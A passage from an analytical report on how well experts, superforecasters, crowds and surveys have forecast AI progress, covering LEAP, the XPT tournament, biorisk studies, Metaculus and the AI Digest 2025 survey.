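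Panelists disagree widely on some questions, which a median forecast would not show. For example, when they forecast what share of the revenue from newly approved U.S. drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter of the experts said more than half and another quarter said less than 10%.

### Adoption

The first three waves produced these median forecasts from experts:

| | Recent level | 2030 | 2040 |
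|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use AI daily for companionship or emotional support | 6% | 15% | 30% |
| AI's share of U.S. electricity use | 1% | 7% | 12% |

Experts also expected driverless cars to provide 20% of U.S. ride-hailing trips in 2030. They expected AI's share of electricity use to rise sevenfold by 2030 but less than double in the ten years after that.

Members of the public expected slower progress than experts on most questions. For example, the public's median forecast for the share of work hours assisted by AI in 2030 was 10%, compared with the experts' 18%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed they tended to expect a little less progress.

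Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and few were statistically significant. This is some reassurance that AI company employees, who have a financial interest in the technology, aren't driving the results. But most of the groups have only about 60 members, so the surveys could easily miss moderate differences.

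### Investment, valuations and hiring

Experts expected annual private investment in AI, on LEAP's narrow measure, to double between 2024 and 2030, reaching $260 billion. That is growth of about 12% a year, which is modest for a booming industry.

The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, asked about AI companies and their infrastructure. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that leading AI companies were worth $14.2 million per employee in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert forecast $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. Experts were uncertain even about 2026. The typical expert gave a 25% chance to $13 million or less and a 25% chance to $21 million or more, which is above the median forecast for 2030.

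The panel also forecast when three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of at least $10 billion. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by the end of 2032, the median superforecaster by the end of 2033 and the median member of the public by the end of 2031. All three groups gave it a 5% chance by the end of 2027.

People with up to a year of experience made up 7% of new hires at 15 top technology companies, down from 15% in 2019 and 2023. Experts expected almost no recovery by 2040, with a share of 7.8%, while superforecasters expected 10%.

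Large data centres had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. The median expert forecast was 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, compared with 86 for superforecasters and 83 for the public. The agency's projections run from 62 to 108, with a midpoint of 85. All three groups came close to that already published midpoint, so on this question the panel added little beyond confirming that experts find the official range believable.

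### Artificial general intelligence

LEAP's experts gave their median AGI date of 2050 in the eighth wave, held in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that they also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039, assuming it arrives before 2100. They put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2039 is roughly 20%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier median date of 2047.

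Leaders of the main AI companies have predicted that human-level or superhuman AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029. LEAP's experts expect it decades later, but informed opinion varies enough that a date in the 2030s is not a fringe view.

### The time-horizon forecast

The eighth wave also covered METR's time horizons, which can be checked much sooner. METR fits a curve relating an AI agent's chance of completing a task to the time the task takes a skilled professional. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent an 80% chance of success. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

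When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours. The panel's median forecasts were:

| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year when the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

METR's May 8 result of 3 hours and 6 minutes was for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The result exceeded the public's forecast and came within 20 minutes of the experts' forecast, with more than seven months to go.

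The experts' forecast almost exactly matches a trend extrapolation. If horizons double every seven months, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025, a horizon of 1.5 hours in April grows to 3.4 hours by the end of December. The hundreds of panelists may have reached their forecast in other ways. Starting the same calculation from the May result gives 6.7 hours.

Experts' longer-range forecast fits the trend less well. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to 8 hours in 2030 is only one and a quarter doublings, or one every two to three years. Experts apparently expected growth to continue at its usual pace for eight months and then slow to less than a third of it. If the trend of doubling every seven months continued from the May result, it would reach 8 hours in early 2027.

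A single expert using similar reasoning did no better. In January 2026, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The trend implied a little under 20, but she raised her forecast because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 5 for the previous record holder. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts already seemed much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks long enough to challenge the best models.

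LEAP's question resolves at the end of December 2026. Companies have released many newer models since May, so the record will very probably exceed the experts' median if METR can still measure it. METR warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues said in a November 2026 METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

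Even the May result depends on statistical choices. METR (2026) estimated in March that better modelling might raise its 80% horizons by about 20%, though it could not rule out any increase from zero to 50%. A 20% increase would turn 3 hours and 6 minutes into 3 hours and 43 minutes, above the forecasts of all three groups. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting humans' failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A question about the doubling time would therefore have been a fairer test of the panel than one about the horizon itself.

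The doubling time also has problems. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the historical trend may come from the easier increase.

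A long horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't mean that AI can do ordinary work of the same length, because those tasks are self-contained and have clear measures of success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers the company's own research, reports that in October agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Their success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

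### Catastrophic risk

The ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026, covered harm from AI. Experts forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They forecast this first assuming slow AI progress up to 2030, and then assuming rapid progress.

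| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is about twelvefold. In the rapid scenario, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%.

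Calculating an overall risk from these numbers would require a probability for each scenario, including the moderate one. LEAP's earlier scenario question can't supply those probabilities, because it was about how panelists would vote. Estimates of small probabilities also depend heavily on the form of the question, as the institute's earlier survey about human extinction showed. The 0.08% itself therefore deserves little trust, but the table shows that experts think faster progress is considerably more dangerous.

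The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause a smaller disaster by the end of 2050, meaning an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

Panelists also forecast losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI, which doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. If losses kept doubling every three years, they would reach about $84 billion. So experts expected losses to grow more slowly even if AI can match or surpass the best humans at most things. They may have good reasons, since three years is a short trend, but comparing this forecast with a naive baseline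 will be informative.

Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the U.S., the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the U.S. government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute decided that this did not resolve the question, because Anthropic had already released both models.

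### Expected benefits

The tenth wave ran from June 16 to July 7, 2026, and covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Experts expected U.S. life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 by 2100 in the rapid scenario and 85 in the slow one.

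The experts were more restrained about economic growth. Advanced economies have grown by about 2% a year for two decades, and the experts expected 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of 10% or more. Emerging and developing economies would grow by about 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some panelists argued that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poorer countries' usual route to development.

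Few forecasters expected AI to make people much more satisfied with their lives. In 2025, average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, and no group's median forecast was above 6.1 in any scenario. Panelists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the average much.

### How opinions moved

In the first wave, panelists forecast how AI's effect on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. They used a scale on which level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. The institute repeated the question nine months later, in spring 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times.

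| Average expected level | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Experts moved up by a fifth of a level, and the gap between them and superforecasters halved. The share of experts who considered a "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The same people answered both times, so new recruits cannot explain these changes.

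Individual answers changed less uniformly than the averages suggest. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. This last group expected much less from AI than they had nine months earlier, despite the progress made in that time.

The convergence between experts and superforecasters is hard to interpret. Both groups may have responded to the same evidence, but LEAP also publishes its results, so panelists can see what others said and move towards it. LEAP does not plan to resolve this question, so no outcome will show whether the people who changed their minds were right to.

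### The dispute over Wave 5

Respondents in the fifth wave forecast when an AI system would beat the superforecasters' reference score on ForecastBench. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. When the institute published the results in February 2026, it called superforecasters "the most bullish group on automated forecasting progress" in its blog post.

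Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes this description. The company, which sells superforecasters' predictions, points out that many panelists who gave early dates also argued that the milestone wouldn't mean much. The reference score comes from 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on statistical adjustments for difficulty. Many of the questions concern weather, sport or financial data, where access to data matters more than judgement.

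Panelists also noted that the benchmark tests several AI systems every two weeks, so one might pass by luck. For example, if a system slightly worse than the superforecasters has a 5% chance of beating their score in any one test, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent tests is 64%.

Good Judgment was right that the full report explained these doubts and the blog post did not. But the post did say that the significance of the achievement was "debated", and superforecasters did give the earliest date. The word "bullish" misrepresented their forecast about a benchmark as an opinion about AI's forecasting ability.

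AI forecasting has since improved faster than the panel expected. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI systems had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). Parity here means that the difference is too small to detect. This falls short of the clear win that Wave 5 asked about, but it suggests that even 2028 may be too late an estimate.

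### Early evidence on accuracy

The clearest miss so far is on LiveCodeBench Pro, where the experts' median forecast for 2026 was 14% and GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher whatever later models do, so the forecast was certainly too low.

A reader of the institute's post objected that the result came from only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while the four best earlier models had solved one each, or three different problems in total. The reader thought two extra problems were a smaller advance than the percentages implied. The objection is partly fair, since each problem is worth nearly 7 percentage points. But the panel was forecasting the best score of a single model, which rose from one problem to five, while the experts' forecast of 14% amounted to about two.

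AI has also progressed faster in mathematics than many panelists expected. In the second wave, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to another, on the equations of fluid flow, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* If the question resolves "yes" on that basis, the median forecast will get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, and the most sceptical quarter will each score worse than 0.49. These scores will not reflect that the solution came 14 years before the deadline.

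Experts were too cautious in both cases, and their time-horizon forecast seems to be proving too cautious as well. But these are some of the first questions that anyone could check, and a question with a distant deadline can resolve early only if progress is fast. Forecasts that AI would transform drug revenues or employment cannot be proved wrong until their deadlines. The early results are therefore weak evidence about whether experts are also too cautious about adoption, investment or harm.

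Murphy and colleagues hope to use the short-term questions to find the most accurate panelists and then see what they believe about the long term. This requires many resolved questions whose outcomes are reasonably independent. If one unexpectedly good generation of models makes every benchmark forecast too low, the panelists who happened to be optimistic will look skilful on every question.

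## Experts and superforecasters on the same questions

In LEAP, experts and superforecasters answer the same questions, but most of the outcomes are still years away. An older tournament by the same institute, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), has already produced results. It ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on one of these threats or on existential risk in general.

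### How the tournament worked

Participants first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Finally, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate. Participants could revise their forecasts along the way, so the researchers could see what each group believed before it heard from the other.

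The organisers could not wait for outcomes on long-run questions, so they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. This discourages careless answers, but it cannot penalize a mistake that everyone shares. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, writes that there were also prizes for good written explanations, and that the process was meant to reward arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

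### Four months of argument

The two groups disagreed about most things, and most of all about AI.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| Philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 9% | 1% |
| The same by 2050 | 46% | 21% |
| Year of "advanced AI" | 2046 | 2060 |

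"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass for human in a two-hour adversarial conversation, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge* from about 100 hours of play. Few experts answered the AI questions. Nine AI specialists gave a date for advanced AI, and five answered the question about Bostrom.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes experts and superforecasters as closest on nuclear war, measured in percentage points. The median expert put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.55%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.074%. The gap is about half a percentage point, but the expert estimate is about seven times as high.

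Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of discussion. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and felt freer to do so on questions where they would never be embarrassed by being wrong. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

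Participants offered more mundane explanations in the comments on the institute's announcement. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting the details in the meantime. He described his team as a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another doubted that comment threads suited such complicated subjects. One commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. The XPT may therefore be better evidence about long online tournaments than about whether experts and superforecasters can persuade each other. The institute examined that question again in a later discussion experiment.

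The experts were also an unusual group. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and that movement has long been concerned with AI risk. Some of the gap between the groups probably reflects who signed up rather than what experts learn from studying a subject.

Hadshar reports that the spread of superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%. The superforecasters may have converged with each other because they shared good evidence or because they deferred to colleagues with strong records. If they deferred, 30 superforecasters provided much less independent information than 30 people forecasting separately would have.

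The institute also found that the participants best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. It is testing this skill as an early sign of reliability. It isn't clear that the skill has much to do with forecasting events accurately, because people often assume that others agree with them, and those who hold typical views will then predict others' forecasts well.

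In a survey after the tournament, the median expert gave a 16% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 10% chance that this would happen by 2100. The superforecaster medians were 3.75% and 3%. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the medians could fall only if some respondents were inconsistent. The survey called the 2070 event "transformative AI" and described the 2100 event only in terms of growth, so respondents may have been reacting to the label. They also received no reward for accuracy.

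### The first 38 outcomes

By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59 questions, probably because many asked about several dates.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

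| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (school mathematics contests) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters did worse on all four questions. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios in the table would multiply, making the results about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four outcomes depend on how fast language models improved after 2022, and three involve mathematics or exams. If they count as a single surprise, the experts' advantage is closer to the ratio of the two groups' average forecasts,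 which is 2.5, and chance could easily account for an advantage that modest.

Participants last changed their forecasts on October 31, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, so the results may not show how either group would have done in another year.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and was not statistically significant. Experts lost on climate technology what they had gained on AI:

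| Outcome in 2024 | Actual | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $4.50 | $3.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.60 |

In both fields, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This helped their accuracy in AI, where progress was fast, and hurt it in climate technology, where progress was slow. The AI and climate specialists were mostly different people, so the overall tie doesn't mean that AI specialists and superforecasters predict AI progress equally well. The AI specialists could be better at it, but four related outcomes are too few to establish that.

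Both experts and superforecasters did far better than the educated members of the public whom the institute used for comparison. The public's average score was 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or about the 3rd percentile. Careful selection mattered a great deal, but it made little difference whether the organisers chose forecasters for knowledge or track record.

Combining the forecasts also helped. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which would put it near the 84th percentile. A median can outperform individuals when they make different mistakes. Suppose three people forecast the same three quantities, which all turn out to be 10. Each person gets two right and says 30 for the third, but each is wrong about a different quantity. The median is 10 every time, so it is more accurate overall than any of the three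 people.

The typical individual beat neither of two naive baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". There is weak evidence that the median forecast beat "no change", but it did not beat the trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. When such an event does not occur, a person who gave it a 5% chance scores slightly worse than a rule that assumed nothing would happen.

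This result should worry anyone who pays for forecasts of slow-moving quantities. It is weaker evidence about AI forecasts, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI. A forecast of "no change" must have done badly on benchmarks where scores rose so much, and an overall average doesn't show how well trend extrapolation did on them.

### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organisers had hoped, as LEAP's researchers still do, that accuracy on near-term questions would show whose long-run forecasts to trust. The institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their views on risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

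With only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, luck has a large effect on who ranks as accurate, which alone would weaken any correlation. A deeper problem is that the two sides mostly agreed about the near future. According to a passage that a commenter quoted from the tournament's report, the people most and least concerned about AI gave similar answers on 45 shorter-run indicators. When people make the same near-term predictions, the outcomes cannot show which of them is right about 2100. A useful test would need questions on which the worried and the unworried expect different things within a few years.

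More questions resolve in 2030, including the one about Bostrom. That question has the advantage that the groups clearly disagree on it, but its outcome depends on a single philosopher's opinion.

### Spending on training

The XPT also provides one of the few early tests of forecasts about AI investment. Participants forecast how much developers would spend on computing for the largest single AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

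| | 2024 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | $35 million | About $100 million |
| Superforecasters' 95th percentile | $70 million | $250 million |
| Experts' median | $60 million | About $180 million |

The 95th percentile here is the median of the figures that superforecasters thought spending had a 5% chance of exceeding. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar calculates that the superforecasters' central forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that spending on the largest experiment will double every 8.4 years, reaching only about $300 million in 2050.

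These forecasts soon proved too low. Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI spent $50 million training GPT-4 in 2022, which is more than the superforecasters' median for 2024. OpenAI was already developing the model during the tournament, though the public did not know this. By 2025, the 2030 forecasts had proved too low as well. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 cost $490 million, nearly five times the superforecasters' median for 2030 and almost double their 95th percentile.

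Cost estimates like these are uncertain. The Grok 4 estimate assumes 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $2 an hour, and Epoch AI has also used another method based on hardware depreciation and energy costs. But even if Grok 4 cost half as much as estimated, it would still have exceeded both groups' medians for 2030 five years early. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, based on Epoch AI's data, shows the cost of the most expensive training run rising about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026.

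Discussion seems to have made the experts' forecasts worse. A reader commenting on Cotra and Piper's *Language models surprised us* (2023) pointed out that the experts' forecasts started much higher than the superforecasters' and came down during the tournament, while the superforecasters' rose only slightly. Many participants had started from current costs, which some teams put at about $10 million, and multiplied them by a modest factor. Between 14 and 21 experts answered the questions that Hadshar analysed, and only five or six of them were AI specialists, so this was hardly a test of what the AI industry expected.

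One expert, Ajeya Cotra, came closer with her 2020 forecast of a $1 billion training run by 2025. She became less confident in 2022, after technology shares fell, but in 2023 she and Piper still expected spending to pass that mark. If Grok 4 was the most expensive run of 2025, her forecast was about twice the actual cost. Assuming steady growth, the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2030 imply about $42 million for 2025, less than a tenth of the actual cost.

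Trend extrapolation also did better, although the results depended heavily on the choice of trend. One XPT team noted that an older trend would have required spending of $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than the largest companies' total budgets. They were right to reject it, but a slower trend would have helped them. Hadshar reports that Epoch AI built a model of AI timelines in 2023 using past trends, with spending growing by 34% to 91% a year from a base of $60 million. That gives between $108 million and $220 million in 2025, still far too low but much closer than the XPT medians. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Epoch AI chose its figures after GPT-4 came out.

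The cost of the largest training run is a narrow measure of investment, because companies also pay for experiments, failed runs and serving models to customers. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's total spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. The XPT had no question about that total, but participants who expected the cost of the largest run to grow by less than 20% a year would probably have been surprised by this growth.

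### Biological risk from language models

In a later study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters whether language models would make epidemics more likely. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028 at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if, by early 2026, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The generalists' answers were similar.

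Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The error matters more because the participants' own forecasts depended on this result. A consistent forecaster who gives 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test must give AI at most a 20% chance of passing, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

Participants thought safeguards could remove most of the added danger. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. With protections against misuse of the models and mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4%.

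Experts had predicted that the risk would rise fivefold, to 1.5%, if the condition came true, and it has. But when Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters after o3's result for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, the median was again 0.3%, for a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. These forecasters were largely or entirely different people from the earlier group, and some may not have known about o3.

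The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of a randomized trial. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had language models from mid-2025. The forecasts were for the share of each group that would complete all three core tasks:

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
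|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Forecasters had been too cautious about AI's test scores, but all the groups overestimated how much the models would help novices do laboratory work. Although the models could pass a written test about such work, the trial found no statistically significant difference between the two groups of novices, and so no evidence that the models helped.

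Superforecasters came closest to the actual percentages, and virologists were furthest away. But the virologists' largest mistake was about beginners without AI. The difference between their medians with and without AI implies that AI would add 10 percentage points, and the superforecasters' medians imply 8, so the two groups were similarly wrong about AI's effect. There were only 17 virologists. Parry and colleagues consider the ranking of the groups robust because it held in more than 75% of random resamplings, but that is not very strong support.

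After learning the result, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030.

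## Open crowds, yearly surveys and prediction markets

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, answer the yearly survey from the website AI Digest, or trade in a prediction market, whereas the organisers of LEAP and the XPT decided whom to invite. The open methods have produced many more resolved questions than the expert panels, so there is more evidence about their accuracy.

### How Metaculus combines forecasts

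Metaculus's Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Suppose three people gave an event 20%, 25% and 30% last year, and two more gave it 60% and 70% after yesterday's news. The ordinary median is 30%. If each of the new forecasts counts twice, the median is 60%. The weighting lets the aggregate respond to news before everyone has updated their forecasts, but it also lets a few active users change the aggregate substantially.

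The version that also takes account of forecasters' records, called the Metaculus Prediction, extremizes the result as well.

Metaculus staff score both aggregates over the whole life of a question. A forecast that stood for two months counts twice as much as one that stood for a month, so a crowd that was wrong for a year and right in the final week still gets a poor score.

### The 2023 review

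In 2023 the staff reviewed every resolved AI-labeled question on the site. The questions covered capabilities, funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Users had entered about 24,000 forecasts.

| Lower is better | 64 yes-or-no questions (Brier score) | 88 questions about a quantity or date (CRPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
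| Uninformative forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The review was partly a reply to an analysis of a smaller set of AI questions, which had put the crowd's Brier score at 0.237 and called its performance "near chance". Metaculus staff answered that the crowd scored 0.207 on the full set and that the questions were probably hard. They simulated outcomes assuming the crowd's average probabilities were exactly right, and the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the simulations.

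The crowd probably knew something, because its average score of 0.207 is a little under two standard deviations better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. This assumes that the correct probability for all 64 questions was 70%, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.023. But if 29% of the questions resolved "yes", someone who answered 29% every time would have scored 0.206.

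The result for quantities and dates is firmer. Metaculus staff calculated a less than 0.1% chance that the uninformative forecast would match the crowd by luck. But that forecast gives weight to values that no informed person would take seriously. A trend line would usually beat it too, and the review did not compare the crowd with one.

### The AI Progress Tournament

In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, commissioned AI questions from Metaculus, with prize money for forecasters. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, tested the Metaculus Prediction for bias by checking where each outcome fell within the forecast distribution. If the forecasts were unbiased, outcomes should land above the median about as often as below it.

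Across all the questions, the crowd's overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. AI systems scored higher on benchmarks than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of new research papers grew more slowly than it expected. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though chance could explain that.

Prieto saw problems with concluding that AI was advancing rapidly on tests while the wider world lagged behind. Some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and have little to do with AI. The paper counts covered periods of about six months, so they may have depended more on conference deadlines than on growth.

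The crowd's accuracy was unimpressive. Its average logarithmic score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and an even spread of probability scores zero. On about 30% of the tournament questions, the crowd did no better than an even spread. It was also overconfident when it was too optimistic. In those cases, the outcome fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and the 50th, although with calibrated forecasts it would fall in the second range four times as often.

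Between 25 and 100 people answered each question, and Prieto found no relation between the number of forecasters and the score. One would expect this if people who follow AI make similar mistakes.

A mix of top forecasters and AI safety experts answered an earlier series of Metaculus questions, with a much better average score of 1.77. This may suggest that selecting forecasters helps, but the average covers only 11 questions, and they may have been easier.

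Most of the tournament's outcomes came before, or very soon after, the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results may be little evidence of how well the same crowd would forecast AI now.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

AI Digest recruited forecasters through its newsletter and posts on X, and 421 people forecast how AI would progress in 2025. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes the forecasters as mostly junior. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

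This group expected much more from AI than most people did, so it is a good test of whether enthusiasts exaggerate.

| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
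| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches a strong solution by human experts. The median forecast for the benchmark was almost exactly right, but the outcome comes from Google's Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and untested models might have scored higher.

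The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards. Roughly a third of respondents answered before the announcement, and the combined median was close to the actual score because the low and high forecasts offset each other.

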